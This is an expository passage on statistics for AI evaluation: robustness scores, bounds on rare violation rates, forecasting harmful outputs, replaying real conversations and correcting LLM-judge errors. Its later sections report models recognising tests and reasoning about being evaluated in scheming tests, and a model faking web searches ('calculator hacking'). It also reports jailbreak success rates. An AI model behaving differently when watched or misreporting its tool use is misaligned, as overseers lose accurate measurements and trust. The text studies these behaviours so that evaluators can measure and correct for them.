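Suppose a model labels three photos correctly under 100%, 97% and 80% of perturbations. Its mean accuracy under perturbation is 92%. With ρ = 0.05, two of the three photos count as robust, and with ρ = 0.01 only one does. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) applies the same idea in another form, reporting the probability of a consistent answer for each image. An adversarial test shows only whether that probability is below one.

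Robey and colleagues also trained models for this goal. They minimised the CVaR of the loss over perturbations, because it is never lower than the corresponding quantile and is much easier to minimise. On CIFAR-10, with each colour value free to move by up to 8, the results included these:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Mean under random perturbation | ProbAcc(0.01) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
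| Standard | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Against attacks (DALE) | 84.8% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

DALE was the best of the earlier methods on ProbAcc(0.01). The new method beat the best earlier one by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 points on SVHN (photos of house numbers) and 0.2 points on MNIST, so the benefit was clear only on CIFAR-10. The new method also kept almost all of the clean accuracy that DALE lost.

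The last column shows what the tolerated 1% of failures can include. For nearly nine photos in ten, the model was right under at least 99% of random perturbations, yet an attack found a perturbation that made it wrong for almost every photo. Part of the reason is that an image has thousands of colour values, and a random perturbation rarely changes them in the combination that causes an error. In a simplified problem with two classes, Robey and colleagues proved that the loss of accuracy from requiring robustness vanishes as the number of input values grows if any fixed fraction of failures is tolerated, but remains if none are.

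Testing for a small ρ also requires many samples. If a tester draws 100 perturbations per photo and allows one failure, a photo with a true failure rate of 2% still passes 40% of the time.

### When nobody knows the distribution

Probabilistic robustness depends on how often each perturbation occurs, which testers seldom know. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed an early version that requires similar inputs to produce similar outputs with at least a stated probability. They suggested using a standard distribution if the real one is unknown. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, advised choosing a distribution that reflects the changes the model should withstand. They found that robustness carried over well from one distribution to another, so the chosen distribution did not have to match the real one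 exactly.

A method first published in November 2025 instead searches for the least favourable distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, define the score of an image as the lowest probability of a correct answer under any distribution ω in an allowed set Ω:

$$\min_{\omega\in\Omega}\ P_{\delta\sim\omega}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The true score lies between the adversarial result and the probabilistic robustness under any single distribution in Ω. If Ω includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, the score equals the adversarial result, because the least favourable distribution applies the most harmful perturbation every time.

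To estimate the score, a small neural network learns a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions that makes the classifier fail as often as possible. The tester then draws perturbations from this mixture and applies them to new images. The results below are for CIFAR-10 images that each model labels correctly when clean, with colour values free to move by up to 16:

| Model | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned distribution |
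|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97.2% | 95.3% | 76.3% |
| WideResNet50 | 96.3% | 94.2% | 81.3% |
| ResNet50 | 94.9% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| VGG16 | 93.4% | 89.1% | 74.5% |

The models rank in the same order under both kinds of ordinary noise, which fits the 2019 finding that results carry over. But under the learned distribution, ResNet18 drops from first to third. A tester who knows that the real perturbations resemble ordinary noise can probably use either kind to rank these models, but the ranking may not hold for more structured perturbations.

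The learned figures are less conservative than they appear, because any distribution the search finds gives only an upper bound on the true minimum. Other results from the same experiments show that this bound can be far too high. For ResNet18, perturbations that could depend on both the image and its label gave 76.3%, while perturbations that depended on the label alone gave 64.9%. The first kind includes the second as a special case, so its true minimum is at most 64.9%, and the 76.3% figure is at least 11 points too high.

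The comparison between models is also uncertain. ResNet50's score fell from 86.8% to 80.1% when the search used image features from ResNet18 instead of ResNet50. When each model was given its lowest score across the feature sources tested, ResNet50 still ranked first among the four, but its lead over ResNet18 shrank from about 10 points to 4. Wang and colleagues present the score as a complement to the other two kinds of test.

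### The choice of weights and the effort of the search

All of these measures except a true maximum over a fixed set depend on a distribution, even when nobody states one. Quantiles over templates give each template equal weight, and all-k success depends on the mix of tasks. In the ten-condition example, A has the lower mean error as long as snow makes up less than 20% of tasks. On the mean of the worst fifth (the CVaR), B does better once snow makes up more than 4%. A tester who doesn't know whether the true share is 2% or 10% can therefore be confident that A has the lower mean error, but can't tell which has the lower CVaR.

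A maximum needs no weights, but it depends on which conditions the tester includes. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) notes that removing the worst example would probably change a worst-case score, while a mean depends on how testers sample the examples. If the tester left snow out, A's worst error would fall from 60% to 10%, and A would beat B on every measure of error in the first table.

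Even with a fixed set, the measured maximum depends on how thoroughly the tester searches. In the experiments with learned distributions, a three-step attack left ResNet18 correct on 3.1% of the images, a ten-step attack on 0.05%, and the stronger AutoAttack on none. Someone who stopped after three steps might have concluded that a few images were robust.

Some published worst-case scores also contain an average. In the sensor-fault benchmark of Windmann and colleagues, a model's headline score is its degradation under the most damaging of eight faults, but the score for each fault is a mean over mild and severe versions. If a fault doubled a model's error in the milder half of the tests and made it ten times as large in the severe half, the fault's score would be a sixfold increase. An operator whose sensors usually fail severely would therefore need the results for the severe half.

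## How well do test results predict rare violations in use?

A product with millions of users can produce thousands of violations of a kind that never appeared in testing. Suppose the airline tests its customer-service agent on 3,000 requests, drawn independently and at random from those customers make, and the agent breaks no rule. The measured violation rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher.

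If the true rate is p per request, the chance that all n requests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million uses would lead to 10,000 violations. The airline would need 30 million clean tests to lower the bound to one violation in 10 million uses.

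The bound applies only to violations the judge can detect. If the judge misses half of all violations, 3,000 tests without a recorded violation are still compatible with a true rate of 0.2%.

When a test does find violations, the exact binomial interval gives both ends of the plausible range. With k violations in n tests, the lower end is the rate at which k or more violations would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would:

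$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025\qquad\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

| Violations in 3,000 tests | Measured rate | 95% interval | Violations in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0008% to 0.19% | 80 to 19,000 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.02% to 0.29% | 2,100 to 29,000 |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.16% to 0.61% | 16,000 to 61,000 |

The upper end of the range is about four times the lower end with ten violations, and more than 200 times the lower end with one.

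### Repeated runs of the same task

These calculations require independent tests, but evaluators often run each task several times. Suppose the airline's 3,000 tests were ten runs each of 300 different requests, and a few requests make the agent break a rule in half of its runs while the rest never do. Ten runs would almost always expose such a request, so if evaluators see no violations, they can conclude only that fewer than about 3/300, or 1%, of requests cause them. The violation rate could still be 0.5%, which is 50,000 violations in 10 million uses and five times the 0.1% given by 3/n.

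For a non-zero count, a common correction replaces n with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, which is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always give the same result. With ten runs per task and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 tests give about as much information as 545 independent tests (3,000/5.5). If the agent broke a rule in 30 of the 3,000, the 95% interval for its violation rate would widen from about 0.7–1.4% to roughly 0.3–2.3%.

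A test with no violations gives no information about ρ, so a cautious evaluator would divide 3 by the number of tasks. New tasks also add more information than repeated runs of old ones, unless the new tasks only change the names and dates in a template.

### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher, the fleet would have to drive this many miles without a death:

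$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million}$$

Test cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about twelve and a half years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring a rate of 1.09 to within 20% with the same confidence would take about 96 deaths, because 1.96/√96 = 0.2, and therefore 8.8 billion miles.

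Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come close to that total, but the calculation applies only if no one died in those miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so crash rates per mile are already enough to distinguish Waymo's cars from human drivers. Miles driven before a software update may also no longer count.

### Testing harder cases and reweighting them

A tester can learn more from the same number of tests by choosing requests that are likely to cause violations, then correcting for that choice. This is called importance sampling. If p(x) is how often request x occurs in use and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test, each violation gets a weight of p(x)/q(x):

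$$\text{estimated rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,v_i$$

Here v is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1% of real requests ask for a refund above $500, but they make up half of the airline's 3,000 tests. Each violation on such a request has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the agent breaks the rule on 15 of these requests and on none of the others, the estimated rate is 15 × 0.02/3,000, or 0.01%. An ordinary random sample of 3,000 requests would contain about 30 large refund requests. At the estimated violation rate, it would have a 74% chance of containing no violations.

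The estimate is much less reliable if violations also occur where the airline doesn't expect them. The airline found no violations in 1,500 tests of ordinary requests, but the violation rate on those requests could still be 0.2%, twenty times the overall estimate. One violation in those tests would have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and raise the estimate from 0.01% to 0.076%.

Evaluators can apply the same correction to a model's answers to a single prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, and 74.0% harmfully at least once when it gave 10,000 randomly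 sampled answers to each. As in attack tests with many attempts, a judge's occasional false alarms could inflate the 74.0% figure.

Generating 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used an altered version of each model that was more likely to give harmful answers. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 1,000 weighted answers per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Across their benchmarks, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling.

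That comparison left out requests with nothing harmful among their 10,000 ordinary answers, so it doesn't check the smallest estimates, one of which is about five in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

Small changes in a request's wording can matter more than the precision of any single estimate. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

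### Rare outputs across many inputs

It is harder to estimate how often inputs from a large population trigger a rare output, because the tester may not know which inputs do so. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of this problem simple enough to check the answers. They used language models with only one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next.

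They estimated the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight types. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model runs. The reference values are themselves rough at the low end, where a token appears on average only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

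Two of the four methods used importance sampling. One sampled individual tokens more often if they tended to push the model towards the rare output. The other changed inputs one token at a time and favoured inputs that brought the model closer to that output, so it could also find tokens that had an effect only in combination.

The other two methods didn't need to find an input that triggered the event. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the top score, then calculated how much of the curve lay beyond zero, where the rare token would rank first. The other split the model's internal state on each input into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which treats the parts as independent. Suppose an output requires two unusual conditions, each present in ten of 10,000 sampled inputs. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.001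 × 0.001, or one in a million, even if no sampled input had both. But if the second condition always occurs with the first, the true chance is one in a thousand.

To score the estimates, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits safety work. Because an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities.

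Both importance-sampling methods did better than recombination, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than always giving the same estimate. On larger models, the importance-sampling method that changed one token at a time did better than the other. Wu and Hilton point out that a single token is an unrealistic target, because a developer could filter it out. Harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens or a series of actions.

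Testers also can't make this adjustment in practice, since it requires the true probabilities they are trying to estimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore introduced a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also tested a different method, multilevel splitting, which expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. The tester scores how close each case comes to the rare event, keeps the closest tenth, generates new cases that are at least as close, and repeats. If a tenth of the cases pass each of four thresholds and 20% of the last group reach the event, its probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.2, or 0.002%.

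Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to a model's internal states. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method had a lower loss than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate. A tester looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer an estimator that errs in that direction.

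Splitting can also work without access to a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power. The study tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 model calls per estimate. The airline would need some measure of how close its agent came to paying an unapproved refund, because a refund either happens or doesn't, whereas length is easy to measure by degree.

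Eshra and colleagues drew their prompts from random points in another model's representation of its vocabulary, and their estimates varied substantially depending on which model they used for this. They describe the results as controlled reference measures for comparing models and caution against reading them as rates in actual use.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A tester can measure how likely ordinary test queries are to produce a failure and extrapolate to rare failures in use, rather than search for those failures directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 0.1% will probably look safe if the tester samples one answer, but it is riskier than one with a probability of 0.0001%.

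They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, gives reasons to expect that the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale when ψ is high:

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

The tester fits a and b to the ten scores, extends the line to a share of one in n, and converts the score back into a probability. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows below. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by 0.75:

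| Share of queries at least this risky | −ln p | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% | Forecast |

The riskiest of a million queries would have about a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer, compared with 0.1% for the riskiest query in the test. The chance of at least one harmful answer can also be high across many queries, even if it is low for each one.

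Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries on two Claude models, each before and after safety training, to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computing, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer.

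The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error there was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

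Only 34% of the main forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of the bell-curve forecasts. A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), offers an explanation. The usual way of placing the ten highest scores on the graph makes the fitted line slightly too steep on average, which pushes forecasts up.

But they also found that the method can err badly in the other direction. For all eleven models they tested, it underestimated the highest probability that an answer to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude), even though the larger set was only about eight times the size of the test.

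Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions that can fail. The scores may not continue in a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of query that causes the worst failures. If one query in 10,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million uses will include about 100. Extrapolating from the other queries can't reliably predict what happens on those 100.

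They propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, a password-guarding game and a grid with rare traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, the median reduction was smaller, at a factor of 3.3.

Angell and colleagues also forecast risk on unseen queries, using their estimates of the chance that a query gets any harmful answer. If F(τ) is the share of queries for which this chance is at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Their predictions were reliable, but the test was fairly easy because there were only 2.3 times as many new queries as old ones, and both sets came from the same 309 requests, each reworded 25 times.

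### Checking the results as they arrive

The 3/n bound and the exact interval are valid only if the tester decides in advance how many tests to run. Suppose the true violation rate is 0.1%, and a tester plans to declare the rate below 0.1% after 2,995 tests with no violations. The chance of a false declaration is 5%. Now suppose a tester who finds one violation continues to about 4,740 tests and makes the same declaration if there isn't a second. The chance rises to 7.6%, and it increases further with every extension.

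E-values let a tester check results repeatedly while still limiting the chance of wrongly rejecting a hypothesis. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Someone who starts with $1 in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. A tester whose winnings reach $20 can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, however often they checked.

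*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) gives an example in which a robot might end up closer to an obstacle than predicted. The hypothesis is that this happens on at least 10% of steps. The evidence against this hypothesis starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.55 after each step where it happens (a bad step) and by 1.05 after each step where it doesn't (a good step). If exactly 10% of steps are bad, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the evidence stays the same on average. After 62 good steps in a row, the evidence reaches 1.05⁶², or just over 20.

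A fixed test would need only 29 good steps, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. A tester could match this by betting everything at each step, but one bad step would then permanently reduce the evidence to zero. Smaller bets take longer but allow recovery. Against a violation rate of 0.1%, for example, half-size bets need 5,993 clean tests instead of 2,995, and each violation adds about 1,385 more to that number.

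General-purpose intervals that allow continuous checking of results can be far too wide for rare violations. A formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a margin of 3.2 percentage points after 3,000 tests, so finding no violations would leave an upper limit of 3.2% on the violation rate, rather than 0.1%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends e-values to audits in which earlier results influence the choice of later tests.

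Continuous checking doesn't guarantee that a low rate will stay low. Trakas and colleagues note that their certificate shows only that the risk was below the limit at some point in the past, so they add a buffer for later increases.

### Models that recognise a test

Running more tests gives a more precise estimate of the violation rate under test conditions, but it doesn't help predict the rate in use if the model behaves differently there. A model might do so because it detects when it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as coming from tests or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Many of its judgements seemed to be based on obvious features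 of format, such as exam-style questions.

Those figures measure whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about being tested while working. Its written reasoning gives more direct evidence of that. In 26.8% of cases in tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers don't want), GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

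*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced test results. The effect could be large. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of conversations it believes are real and 0.01% of those it believes are tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate will be about 0.011%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use will be about 0.096%, almost nine times as high. Tests could also overstate the rate in use, if a model breaks rules more freely when it believes that nothing is at stake.

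### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has responded by testing new models on conversations that users had with old ones. It described this approach in late 2025 in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, and Williams and colleagues later measured how well it predicts violation rates. They take a real conversation with identifying details removed, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model judges the reply. The share of replies that show a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release, which the same judge then measures.

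One study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% of real conversations it classified that way.

Most of the 60 forecasts for three models were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is less informative than the size of the errors. A high correlation is easier to get when some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and forecasts that were five times too high for every kind would have a correlation of 1.

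A stricter test compares the replay forecasts with the assumption that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better overall. They were more useful for larger changes, and were closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Across the releases, there were 13 changes of that size. Replay predicted the direction of 12 correctly, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

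The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay system and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

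The same judge produced both the forecast and the observed rate, so their agreement doesn't show that either is the true violation rate. If the judge misses a form of deception in the replay, it will probably miss it after release too. The study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users of the coding agent Codex, so the forecasts' accuracy may not carry over to them.

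Codex is harder to replay because an agent's next step may depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original conversation, the matching code and records of past tool calls. A model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

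Outsiders, who can't replay private conversations, can use public ones instead. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

Replay has the same difficulty with very rare violations as any other random sample. If a million replayed conversations contain no catastrophic failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is three per million uses, or 30 in 10 million. If the true rate is one in 10 million, a million conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a case. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and reweighting the results. That could reduce the number needed, but old conversations may not reveal failures involving a tool the previous model didn't have.

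## When can two systems be compared?

Suppose two companies each offer the airline a customer-service agent. One reports an attack success rate of 5% and the other 12%. The first agent may not be safer, because its maker may have allowed one attempt per goal while the other allowed ten. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They require that the numbers estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and that each number be a valid measurement of its quantity. Both requirements also apply to violation rates and robustness scores.

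### Any of 392 responses, or just one

A comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B-chat, an older language model from Meta, fails the first condition. The newer method had a success rate of 0.89 and the older one 0.31. But the testers collected 392 responses to each harmful request for the newer method, picked the most promising one and counted a success if that response was harmful. They judged a single response to each request for the older method. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

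The extra responses could account for the whole gap. A success rate of 89% over 392 responses is compatible with a per-response rate as low as 0.56%, if every response has the same independent chance of success, or as high as 89%, if the same requests succeed every time. The older method's 31% lies between these values, so we can't tell from the published figures which method does better per response.

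Chouldechova and colleagues also checked a study of 17 attack methods, the best of which scored 88% on a smaller Llama 2 model with about 50 attempts per request. When they sent that model each plain request 50 times, 83% of the requests got at least one harmful response. The five-point gap is approximate because they used a different judge, but most of the other methods had scored below 60% on this model. Anyone who claims that an attack method works should therefore give the plain request the same number of attempts.

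The first condition also rules out comparing one agent's violations per task with another's violations per action, or one model's robustness loss in percentage points with another's loss expressed as a ratio.

### One judge with different errors on each system

Two numbers can estimate the same kind of quantity and still mislead, because the judge makes more mistakes on one system than on the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, systems A and B both give harmful responses to exactly half of the test requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. With 1,000 responses per system, the counts are:

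| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful responses that the judge flags | 76% of 500 = 380 | 90% of 500 = 450 |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 16% of 500 = 80 | 30% of 500 = 150 |
| All flagged responses | 460, or 46% | 600, or 60% |
| Correct judgements | 380 + 420 = 800 | 450 + 350 = 800 |

B appears 14 points worse than A, although the two are equally unsafe. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real violations that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If θ is the true violation rate, the expected measured rate is

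$$m=\text{TPR}\times\theta+\text{FPR}\times(1-\theta)$$

Publishing the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is 80% for both systems.

In practice, judges make more mistakes on some models than on others. Two judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, an attack succeeded 24% of the time on Haiku and 40% on Sonnet, two later Claude models, according to a rule-based judge. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

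Poorly chosen test requests can also make a measurement invalid. One set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the set's ten requests about political activities and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable, so a high success rate in that category is a poor measure of safety.

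### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the two error rates are known, solving the equation for θ gives the true violation rate:

$$\theta=\frac{m-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For A this is (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for B it is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges and derive a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the test results.

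Estimating the judge's error rates requires people to label some cases by hand. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Even with unlimited test answers, it takes about 200 hand-labelled ones to make the interval narrower than ten points.

The raw rate is too high when violations are rare and too low when they are common. False positives and missed violations cancel out when the true rate is FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR). For a judge that misses 10% of violations and flags 1% of harmless cases, this is 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. That judge's raw rate is therefore too high whenever the true rate is below about 9%, and most of the rates that developers publish are below that.

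Some testers use a judge only for cases that a program can't settle. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of a task, adds the violations that a program verifies to those that a judge finds in the remaining runs. If the program finds violations in 10% of runs and the judge flags 20% of the rest, the uncorrected total is 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%. Correcting for a judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless runs lowers the violation rate in the remaining runs to (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 12.5%, and the total to about 21%. *ScopeBench* presents the uncorrected figures as its main result and uses the correction to check how much they depend on the judge.

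### When the correction fails

The correction requires a judge that does better than chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this as a true-positive rate (TPR) above the false-positive rate (FPR). The formula divides by the difference between the two rates, so it is undefined when they are equal and magnifies small errors when they are close. With a TPR of 35% and an FPR of 30%, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected one.

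Even a good judge can give a very imprecise estimate of how often a rare violation occurs. Suppose the true violation rate is 0.1%, and the judge misses 10% of violations and flags 1% of harmless cases. In 100,000 tests it flags 90 of the 100 violations and 999 harmless cases, a measured rate of 1.09%. If the tester estimated the false-positive rate from five false alarms in 500 hand-labelled harmless cases, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The corrected violation rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.85%. Here, people can remove the false alarms by reviewing all 1,089 flagged cases. Dividing the 90 confirmed violations by the judge's 90% detection rate then gives the true total of 100 violations.

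*Catching One in Five* (2026), on agents that carry out transactions for customers, points out that when a judge reports a defect rate of 0%, this puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some cases. As a rough illustration, it calculates that if a judge catches about a fifth of defects and reports a rate of 10%, the true rate could be 29% to 56%.

A common mistake when comparing systems is to measure the judge's errors on one system and reuse them for another. Applying A's error rates to B's measured 60% gives (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%. This correction increases the false gap between the systems from 14 points to 23.

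*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case in which an LLM judge ranked two models in the wrong order. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with error rates shared by both models put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model gave a gap of almost zero, but with an interval from −64 to +53 points. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

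Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each system and the difference between them. A large difference is a warning against sharing error rates between the systems, but a small one doesn't make sharing safe. In the example with A and B, TPR − FPR is 0.60 for both systems, but their false-positive rates differ, so sharing still fails. Evaluators should therefore compare both error rates separately.

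The same problem arises between versions of one product. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 programming tasks, using software tests to decide which solutions worked. Correcting the judges' verdicts with error rates from the older version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Lee and colleagues, who developed the correction, had shown that it still works when the mix of cases changes, but only if the judge's errors depend solely on whether an answer is correct. In Li's data, the errors also depended on which agent wrote the solution.

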